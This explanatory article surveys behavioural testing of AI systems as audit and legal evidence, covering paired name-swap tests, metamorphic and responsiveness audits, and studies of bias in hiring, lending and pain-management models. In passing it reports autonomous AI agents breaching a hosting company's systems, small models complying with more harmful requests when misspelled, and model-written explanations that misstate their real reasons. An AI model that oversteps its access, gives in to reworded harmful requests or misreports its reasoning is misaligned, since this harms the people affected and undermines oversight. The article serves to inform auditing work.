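# Behavioural Testing of AI Models as Evidence in Audits and Legal Accountability

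## What a behavioural audit tests, and what counts as evidence

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an AI system against a stated standard, such as a statute, an industry norm or a developer's promise to its customers. Auditors can draw on materials such as documents, logs, training data and interviews with engineers, but a behavioural test relies only on the system's outputs. The tester gives the system chosen inputs, such as a batch of job applications, and records what it returns. Much of this testing checks whether software that screens applicants, approves loans or advises doctors discriminates by race, sex or age.

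*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as judging evidence against a specified claim, a scope (the system or components covered) and criteria for deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. If the parties have not agreed on the criteria, the same data can support opposite verdicts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants, pointing to racial disparities in how often it wrongly flagged people as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both sides could defend their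 figures because they were using different definitions of fairness.

### Who audits, and with what access

Developers audit their own systems, companies hire outside firms to do it, regulators carry out inspections, and academics, journalists and civil-society groups test products uninvited. How much they can learn depends largely on their access. Black-box access allows an auditor only to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also allows an auditor to examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer).

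Writers use "grey-box" for access between black-box and white-box, but they define it differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and other records, but not its weights. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) treat access as a spectrum from the output alone, through the raw scores behind it, to every layer of the model.

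According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, hired auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and outside researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access. This is a rough guide, since a regulator who arrives after an incident may start with only inputs and outputs. Being invited to the company's offices doesn't guarantee much access either. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They worked through seven questions agreed beforehand. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved, so they had less than black-box access to it.

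How much an auditor loses without access to a model's internals depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and measured how well a simulated auditor could estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the internals did. In another experiment, access to the internals was decisive when the simulated auditor had to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The classifiers in the fairness experiment had only five input features, so the figures will not carry over to a commercial hiring product. Still, a large number of queries may help an auditor measure a gap between groups more than access to the weights would. For audits of the leading AI companies, *Frontier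 AI Auditing* (2026) sets black-box access with generous query limits as the minimum, and recommends deeper access where the auditor has to give greater assurance.

### Past outcomes and changed inputs

A behavioural audit for discrimination can use two kinds of evidence. The auditor can collect the system's past decisions and compare how often each group received a favourable one. The auditor can also run an experiment, changing one part of an input (a perturbation) while holding the rest fixed, to see whether the output changes. When the two inputs differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, the experiment is called a paired test or correspondence test.

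Statistics on past outcomes describe what happened to real people but are poor at showing why. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) explains this difficulty in studies of human employers. Researchers see less about each applicant than the employer does, so two people who look alike in the data may have looked quite different to the person hiring. An auditor who finds that a tool selects fewer women faces the same problem, because the tool may be reacting to sex or to something else that differs between the men and women who applied. A paired test removes this doubt because the two inputs differ only in what the auditor changed, but it gives no information about who actually applies.

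US employment law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact means that a practice is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer, in *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule applies to everybody but may exclude more women than men, and it is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for screening software is whether it measures "what the job requires". Burrows formerly chaired the Equal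 Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these rules.

The present administration opposes disparate-impact liability, but it remains in the statute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional. Its opinion covers the agency's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the main federal guidance on testing job applicants. The opinion binds only the EEOC and, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take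 effect in January 2027.

### The impact ratio

Auditors usually summarise outcome statistics with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women to interview, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This tool falls below that threshold and would have to advance at least 32% of women to meet it.

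The figure is simple to compute but easy to overinterpret. Selection rates of 3% and 4% also give 0.75, although the gap is then one percentage point instead of ten. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for the European Data Protection Board, suggests that inspectors start with both the ratio of the two rates and the difference between them. The ratio is also unstable in small samples. If four of ten men and three of ten women advance, it is again 0.75, and one more successful woman would raise it to 1.

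An impact ratio and a paired test measure different things, so a system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a tool screens applications for a warehouse job from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It ignores names and rejects anyone whose employment history has a gap of more than six months. Such gaps are more common among the women in this pool, so 400 men and 300 women advance. An auditor then resubmits all the women's applications under men's names, and the same 300 advance. The tool passes the paired test because there are no discordant pairs (pairs whose members receive different decisions), but its impact ratio is 0.75. Whether the employer has broken the law depends on its justification for the rule about gaps, which neither test assesses.

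Now suppose the vendor drops the rule and retrains the tool on old hiring decisions, and the new version marks down any application with a woman's name. The women have more relevant experience than the men, so 500 women and 400 men would advance on their records alone. The markdown eliminates 100 of the women, which leaves 400 of each sex and an impact ratio of 1, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates would find nothing wrong. When the auditor resubmits the women's applications under men's names, 500 advance. In each of the 100 discordant pairs, the tool rejected a woman because of her name.

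### From fictitious applicants to algorithm audits

Researchers ran paired tests on people long before they ran them on software. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, 2014). In these studies, two testers who differ in race but are otherwise closely matched approach the same landlord or employer, and the researchers compare how each fares. But two human testers never match perfectly, and testers who know the study's purpose may let it affect their behaviour. Fictitious written applications largely avoid both problems, and researchers in Britain were already using them around 1970.

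The best-known American version is the 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a name common among African Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the others, a ratio of 0.67. The gap was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience on a résumé. Because the names were randomly assigned, differences in qualifications could not explain it. The experiment measured invitations to interview, so it could not show who would have got the job or at what wage.

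In a conference paper ten years later, Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to software. They opened with SABRE, an airline reservation system whose owner, American Airlines, ranked its own flights above better ones. In 1984 US regulators responded by requiring disclosure of the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. They observed that no engineer writes a line of code instructing a program to discriminate by race, and that a program's behaviour may depend so heavily on the data it processes that even experts cannot predict it by reading the code. They thought it made more sense to send the program inputs and watch the results.

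They described five designs. Researchers could read the code, survey the platform's users, collect its pages by automated query, create false user accounts run by software, or recruit people to act as testers. In their description, surveys and automated collection involve no controlled manipulation, so it is as hard to establish cause from them as from any other statistics on past outcomes. Software-run accounts and recruited testers allow a proper experiment. They preferred recruited testers to software-run accounts, mainly because they feared that automated accounts would break US computer-crime law.

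The move to software also changed the purpose of audits. Early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, and the result for any one landlord mattered little. An algorithm audit usually targets one company's system, which makes it more like an investigation than a survey, and the company has a strong reason to contest the result.

### Four questions to ask of a result

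That adversarial setting determines what an audit has to withstand. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent and impose a sanction. Here the forum is a regulator or a court, and the company will contest any evidence the auditor presents. Most of the objections it can raise concern four questions.

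A test result must bear on the legal question. In the warehouse example, the paired test provides strong evidence about disparate treatment but almost none about disparate impact. An auditor who reports only that a tool "passed" does not say which claim the test addressed.

An auditor needs to check whether a difference in treatment is distinguishable from noise. In the 2004 experiment, employers favoured the white-sounding names in about 8.4% of advertisements and the African-American-sounding names in about 3.5%. Some differences in either direction will arise for reasons unrelated to race, so a handful of pairs with different outcomes proves little. Many AI models add further randomness because they can give different answers to the same input.

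Another party should be able to repeat a behavioural test. To do so, an opposing expert needs the inputs, the settings and the same version of the system. Once a vendor has updated its model, nobody can rerun an earlier test unless the old version is still available. For this kind of reason, Galdon Clavell has inspectors check for an identified version and a version history.

Galdon Clavell wants auditors to examine a system in actual use, with the data it processes and the people it affects. A hiring product, for example, may combine a general-purpose model with the vendor's instructions, a cut-off score chosen by the employer and a recruiter who can overrule the ranking. A researcher who queries only the underlying model has tested one component, and the employer can fairly reply that it never judged applicants on that component's output alone.

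## Paired tests that change only who the person appears to be

Testers have more control in a paired test of software than in a paired test of people. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so researchers who test employers also vary other details and rely on random assignment to even them out. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and assigned schools, past jobs and page layouts at random (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). A language model normally has no memory of earlier, separate queries, so a tester can submit the same file twice and change only the name.

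### Building the pairs

The tester starts with base profiles, the applications or case notes that every group will share. These should give no hint of the attribute under test. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write résumés with no name, age, photograph, nationality, religion or disability status. The researchers, all but one of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ask the model for some candidates who fit the job and some who clearly don't. An audit that used only qualified candidates could show that a signal of group membership pushes good applicants down, but it would miss a tool that promotes unqualified applicants from a favoured group.

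A profile must also leave the system something to judge. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) included the patient's own pain rating in each case and asked four models to assess the pain. Two of the models repeated the patient's number every time. This copying would have produced equal ratings for every group, so Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating from the main test.

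A test can state group membership outright with a label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", or imply it with a name. Kline and colleagues treated a first name as racially distinctive if more than 90% of the people who have it are of one race. Adding surnames gave them about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. A large pool helps because any single name may also suggest a person's age or class.

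The tester then makes one version of each profile for each signal. Two signals produce a pair, but a design can have more. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) combined two genders with six racial or ethnic groups to make 12 versions of every résumé. They used an automatic check to reject any difference between versions outside the text they had inserted.

That check matters most when a language model writes the versions, because it may alter the qualifications along with the name. Yashwant and colleagues look for such changes by measuring how far the ranking score moves between the base résumé and each version. But bias in the ranking model would also move the score, so a large movement could come from either changed qualifications or that bias. Their example versions also change several details at once. One describes a woman who lives very far from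 the job, speaks French and Arabic, and has a disability. If her ranking fell, the auditor couldn't tell which detail caused the drop, and an employer might defend some of them as relevant to the job.

Finally, the tester gives every version to the system with the same prompt and asks for an answer that a program can read. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Other testers ask for a salary, a rating or a ranking, and the format can affect the result.

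### From answers to a gap

For a yes-or-no decision, the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, in percentage points:

gap = 100 × (acceptance rate for White-sounding names − acceptance rate for Black-sounding names)

Pairs whose members receive the same answer add equally to both rates and cancel out, which leaves only the discordant pairs. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the model accepted only the White-sounding name, and *c* the number in which it accepted only the Black-sounding name. The formula then becomes:

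gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs. The model accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. A significance test on the two counts shows whether chance could plausibly explain the difference.

The importance of a gap depends on how often the model accepts profiles overall. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of all profiles, so its gap amounts to acceptance rates of roughly 92% and 90%, an impact ratio of 0.98. That passes the four-fifths rule, but the corresponding rejection rates are roughly 8% and 10%, so the model rejected profiles with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often.

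### Which applicants the models favoured

Gao and colleagues ran this test on 14 models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and built four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. For the gender test, they compared men and women within each racial group, which gave 48,048 pairs per model. They completed that test for 13 models.

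The table gives the results for six of the models. Positive figures mean the model favoured White-sounding names or men, and negative figures mean it favoured Black-sounding names or women.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Only White-sounding name accepted | Only Black-sounding name accepted | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
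| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | 871 | 904 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured White-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favoured them by about 0.4 points, but those gaps were no longer significant after Gao and colleagues corrected for testing 14 models. The other four showed no significant gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points and two showed no significant gender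 gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction changed because developers altered the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Their data fit that explanation, but the study doesn't test it, and one model is weak evidence about a whole year's releases. Release date also doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will behave. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B four months apart, but their gaps in favour of Black-sounding names were 3.01 and 0.16 points. The task was also artificial because the models saw the employer, job title, location and posting date but no job description.

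For a human baseline, Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 percentage points from the experiment by Kline and colleagues, which they describe as adjusted for employer and occupation. By that figure, GPT-3.5-turbo was more biased than the employers. But Kline and colleagues' headline figure is higher. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 points, which makes the model and the employers about equally biased. Employers contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate.

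### Separating the name from the wording around it

Which group a model favours can depend on the decision the tester asks for. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for each of the 12 versions of 2,484 résumés, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. As a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men, but in the test by Gao and colleagues it accepted women 1.85 points more often. The two studies used different résumés and prompts, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but a vendor couldn't defend a tool that also suggests pay by relying on a test that found no bias in interview decisions.

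The fairness-trained expert role didn't reliably narrow the gap. Keita and colleagues made 15 comparisons of the two roles, one for each combination of five models and three wordings of the salary request. The expert role significantly narrowed the gap in seven and widened it in two.

Besides the name, their male and female versions differed in title (such as Mr. or Mrs.), pronouns, and descriptions that matched gender stereotypes, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". The salary gap could have come from any of these. To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues made new versions of 300 of the résumés. Some combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the descriptions written for women, and others did the reverse. GPT-3.5 was no longer available by then, so they ran the experiment on four models.

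With this design, the total gap is the sum of the two effects. When DeepSeek acted as a recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.47% and the male-coded descriptions raised it by 1.03%, for a total of 2.50%. The descriptions had a significant effect for all four models in both roles. The name, title and pronouns had a significant effect for three models in the recruiter role but only one in the senior expert role.

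Changing the name, title and pronouns had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's salary offers in either role, so its salary gap seems to come mostly from the descriptions. A model that offers more to a "decisive" applicant than to an "empathetic" one may well disadvantage women. But this difference in offers is weaker evidence of disparate treatment, because the model may be responding to the description regardless of the applicant's sex. An auditor who tested only the original versions would have missed this distinction.

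The results for race varied more from model to model. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 gave significantly different estimates in 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups, while Meta's Llama did so in none. Each group's résumés also listed affiliations specific to that group and, for some groups, a language, so the significant differences can't be attributed to race alone.

### Pain management, where the audit detected no bias

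Doctors in the United States give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to White patients. Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. They began with four models that a hospital could run on its own computers and six cases of acute pain. A language model had drafted the cases, and no clinician had reviewed them. Each case appeared under eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated the identity or implied it through one of two names per group. Young and Matthews compared every identity with a White man on the same case.

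They then extended the test to 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with a model's step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. For most configurations, they added 50 cases written by a clinical expert. In 58,080 responses, the models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment.

None of the 1,386 comparisons between identities remained significant after Young and Matthews corrected for the number of comparisons. Six passed a weaker correction within a single model, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or was offered opioids more often than the White man. On the expert's cases, no difference in pain ratings exceeded 0.17 points.

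The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, and the least certain comparison on the expert's cases could not rule out differences of about 16. Nine of the 17 configurations that received those cases also offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else. Young and Matthews therefore have good evidence that the models rated pain equally in short written cases, but for opioids they can say only that they detected no difference.

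The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. On the expert's cases, one model recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of responses and another in 93%. When Young and Matthews ran the same model, Google's Gemma 3, through an online service instead of on their own machine, high-dose recommendations rose by about 25 percentage points. The numerical precision, software and prompt format also differed, so they couldn't isolate the cause. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clean audit of a model applies to its own setup of that model.

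### Auditing one applicant's file

The tests described so far estimate an average over many files, but a rejected applicant will want to know about their own. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a test for individual decisions. The auditor replaces the protected attributes in the applicant's file with those of the more successful group and has the system score it again. If the decision changes, the protected attributes determined the outcome under that system.

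Barach demonstrated the method on a simple statistical model he trained on US census records. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, which stood in for a hiring decision. One applicant, a woman over 40 from a racial minority, scored 28.1 and was rejected. When Barach replaced the protected attributes, the same file scored 66.3 and was accepted. Across the test data, the replacement changed 8.0% of decisions and turned a rejection into an acceptance in 0.90%. These rates describe Barach's model, not any commercial hiring tool.

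A test of one file can reveal effects that an average hides. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had no significant race gap, yet it treated the two candidates differently in 1,775 pairs. The average gap was close to zero because 871 of those pairs favoured the White-sounding name and 904 the Black-sounding one. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model with the clear bias, treated the candidates differently in fewer pairs (1,396). Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern among employers. Men and women fared equally on average, but some companies favoured men and others women.

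The 1,775 pairs should not all be counted as racial discrimination. Barach's model always gives the same score to the same file, so one changed decision is enough to show that the edit to the file caused it. Language models are less consistent, and Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than repeating the question did. Two names also differ in more than race. To show that race decided the outcome for one applicant, a tester would need to resubmit the file several times under several names from each group.

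### Differences that a paired test holds fixed

A well-built paired test supports the causal claim that changing the signal changed the decision for these profiles, with this prompt and this version of the system. Kline and colleagues point out that, legally, an employer influenced by an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, whether out of prejudice or a belief about how productive each group is. They are more cautious about tests that find no difference, because bias may appear only at a later stage of hiring or among applicants who are more or less qualified than the fictitious ones.

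As in the earlier warehouse example, a paired test also misses unequal outcomes that come from facts correlated with group membership. Barach's data show how large this remaining disparity can be. When he reversed every decision that the protected attributes had changed, his model's impact ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for women and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race. Both ratios were still well below the four-fifths threshold.

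Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and weekly working hours, which seem legitimate for the model to use but differ between the groups.

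## Tests that change the wording or the facts of a case

An auditor often has no correct answers to compare a model's outputs with. Nobody can say exactly what credit score an applicant deserves, and once a bank has refused a loan, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct.

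*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts that Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way to test software without knowing the correct output. The tester compares the outputs for two or more related inputs against a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. For example, a bank may not know an applicant's correct score, but it can require that raising only the applicant's income not lower the score. If the score falls, at least one of the two scores is wrong, even if the auditor can't tell which. Once the auditor has written the rule, a program can apply it to any number of cases.

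Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a relation is only a necessary condition for correctness. For example, a system that gave every applicant the same score would satisfy the income rule.

### Invariance and directional tests

An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as rewording a loan application, and checks that the output stays the same. Paired tests on names are a special case. A directional test makes a change that should push the output one way if it has any effect. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, write the two kinds of relation like this:

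invariance: |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| < *ε*

directional, for a score that should not fall: *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) − *ε*

Here *x* is the original case, *x*′ is the altered one, *f* gives the system's score and *ε* is a small tolerance. CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, includes both kinds of test.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments. It applied 36 relations to three models on four tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, for a total of 561,267 tests. In one test, GPT-4 judged whether one sentence followed from another, then changed its answer when the input was paraphrased. The share of tests that violated a relation averaged 18% and ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. In about 27% of tests, the relation held even though the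 model's original answer was wrong, often because the model made a similar mistake on the altered version. The models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

Harmless-looking changes can also reverse a comparison between two models. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) measured how often small open models complied with harmful requests. OLMo 2 7B complied with 22.7% and Llama 3.1 8B with 27.7%, so OLMo looked safer. When the requests contained misspellings, OLMo's rate rose to 54.4% while Llama's fell slightly to 25.8%.

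Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a directional test in hiring in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job descriptions and generated résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications and weaker ones by removing required ones. Nine models compared the candidates and could decline to choose. When the résumés differed by one qualification, the models picked the better candidate in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which AI system had written the résumés. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, the range was 73% to 99%.

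In most of the errors, the model failed to choose between the candidates. The median model selected the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors, though Llama 3.1 8B did so in 65%. A looser relation, which requires only that the stronger candidate not lose, would have counted only those selections as violations. A tool that often fails to identify which candidate has more of the listed qualifications would give an employer a weak defence against a claim of disparate impact.

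### A lending example

Suppose a bank's system scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and approves those that score at least 60. An auditor with black-box access and 1,000 past applications tests this relation: raising annual income by $5,000, all else equal, must not lower the score by more than one point. (The figures are invented. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses a similar rule, that a higher income should bring a larger loan.)

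Even with "all else equal", the auditor must recalculate debt as a share of income if the application lists it, or the altered file will be inconsistent. The auditor also drops 40 applicants who live on a fixed pension, because the extra income would conflict with the rest of their file, which leaves 960 tests.

The score falls by more than one point in 72 of them:

violation rate = 72 ÷ 960 = 7.5%

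One of the 72 applicants scores 61 with an income of $48,000 but 57 with $53,000, so the higher income turns an approval into a refusal. This happens to 18 applicants, or 1.9% of those tested. The auditor should report both rates, the size of the income increase and the tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, the fall from 61 to 57 would not have counted as a violation.

Tests that change one fact at a time can miss errors in how a model weighs two facts against each other. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives an example from credit scoring. A model may lower the score for every additional late payment, as it should, yet penalise a payment 60 to 89 days late less than one 30 to 59 days late. A borrower who was already behind could then get a higher score by paying even later.

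Passing such a test also doesn't show that the system is fair. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that a score that always moves in the right direction can still produce a disparate impact.

### When a violation is a false alarm

Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 of the violations they found by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. One misspelling test turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a reader might not understand. Even a synonym can alter the meaning, so a model may be right to rate a film review as more positive when "superb" replaces "great". If an auditor reports a violation rate without checking a sample by hand, the company can easily object that many of the violations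 may be false alarms.

Edits can also create people who could not exist. Wu and colleagues discard any altered patient record whose changed value is physiologically implausible, such as a resting blood pressure above 220. Limits on individual values won't catch an impossible combination, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid invented combinations by comparing real records that differ in at most two features. However, this method lets the auditor test only the differences that occur in the data.

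Sometimes the relation itself is open to dispute. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, observe that a higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but very high incomes may go with volatile self-employment, so a bank could defend giving a higher earner a lower score. In a pilot on three heart-disease models, Wu and colleagues required that swapping a patient's sex leave the prediction unchanged, and found violations for 28% to 87% of 61 patients. But sex is a recognised risk factor for heart disease, so a doctor might reject that rule. Their full procedure includes a review of each relation by clinicians and a check of its direction against real patient data, but the pilot included neither step.

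Freiesleben and colleagues show that even when a relation is sound, a violation reveals only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case, which is not enough to overturn the applicant's decision. In the lending example, the mistake might be the approval at $48,000 and not the refusal at $53,000. They argue that an applicant has a stronger argument if correcting false information in the file would reverse the decision.

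### Could the person have changed the decision?

A responsiveness audit tests whether someone could get a different decision by changing facts within their control. In lending, those facts include a borrower's debts but not their age. If no feasible change would lead to approval, the borrower has no way to get credit under that model. *Statistical Inference for Model Responsiveness Audits* describes such audits, which need only black-box access, as a tool for regulators and communities.

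In Cheon and colleagues' method, the auditor first specifies which facts can change, in which direction, and what else would change with them. A program then draws random versions of the person's file that follow these rules and submits each one to the system. The share that receives the desired decision is an estimate of the person's responsiveness.

If every version fails, the number of queries determines what the auditor can conclude. Suppose that at least a share *τ* of the feasible versions would succeed. The chance that *n* random draws all fail is then at most (1 − *τ*)ⁿ. To keep the risk of wrongly declaring a person's decision fixed below *α*, the auditor needs

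*n* > log *α* ÷ log(1 − *τ*)

With *τ* at 1% and *α* at 5%, this comes to 299 queries. If none succeeds, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the feasible versions would succeed. A few versions might still gain approval. The method also gives every feasible action equal weight by default, however hard it would be to carry out.

Cheon and colleagues trained models on the records of 29,400 defendants to predict who would be rearrested within three years of release. They then tested whether predictions could change if prior arrests fell, even to zero, and participation in programmes rose, while age and other personal details stayed the same. Of the defendants whom the model expected to reoffend, 17.3% had fixed predictions. Most of these predictions could change when age at release or recorded drug abuse was allowed to vary, which indicates that the model was relying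 on those features. Even a clean record would hardly ever have changed the prediction for these defendants. Since nobody can undo an arrest, the test shows more about what the model ignored than about what the defendants could do.

### Several changes at once

Tests that change one fact at a time can miss facts that matter in combination. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family applying for public housing in the United States that has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Under the rules, either fact alone bars the family. If an auditor lowered only the assets or removed only the home, the family would still be denied, so neither fact would appear to matter. The family would be admitted if the auditor changed both.

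Testing every combination of changes soon requires a large number of tests. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three perturbations at six levels each, counting "no change" as a level. This produces 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, 125 of which alter all three things at once. If the perturbations acted independently, the auditor could multiply the separate results. A system that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes would be right about 50% of the time under all three. Comparing such predictions with tests that combine two changes shows whether independence is a reasonable assumption.

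Arif and colleagues train a second model on the results of tests with one or two changes and use it to predict the results of tests with more. On five image and text tasks, the second model predicted results for three and four changes with an overall error below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer queries. An auditor can use such predictions to decide where to look, but a company could reasonably demand that the auditor test any combination on which a finding depends.

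### Testing the reasons a model gives

A model's own explanation of its decision, which lenders and employers may offer as evidence, can be badly wrong. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit case in which an AI-written explanation omitted the size of the loan, the main reason for the high risk estimate. Three of the explanation's four checkable statements also reversed the direction of the evidence. That check relied on scores estimating each feature's contribution, but an auditor can test an explanation directly by changing a factor the model cites and seeing whether its answer changes.

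Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, turn this into a score. The model answers a question and rates the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. The auditor then replaces one factor at a time with *n* alternatives. For factor *j*, the influence estimate is

*D*ⱼ = (replacements that changed the answer) ÷ *n*

If *p*ⱼ is the importance the model reported and there are *m* factors, the normalised Counterfactual Brier Score is

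CBS = 1 − [(*p*₁ − *D*₁)² + … + (*p*ₘ − *D*ₘ)²] ÷ *m*

A score of 1 means the reported importance matched the measured influence for every factor. In the paper's example, a model has to say which of two candidates is more likely to be hired.

| Factor | Reported importance | Measured influence | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, gender and age | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
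| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
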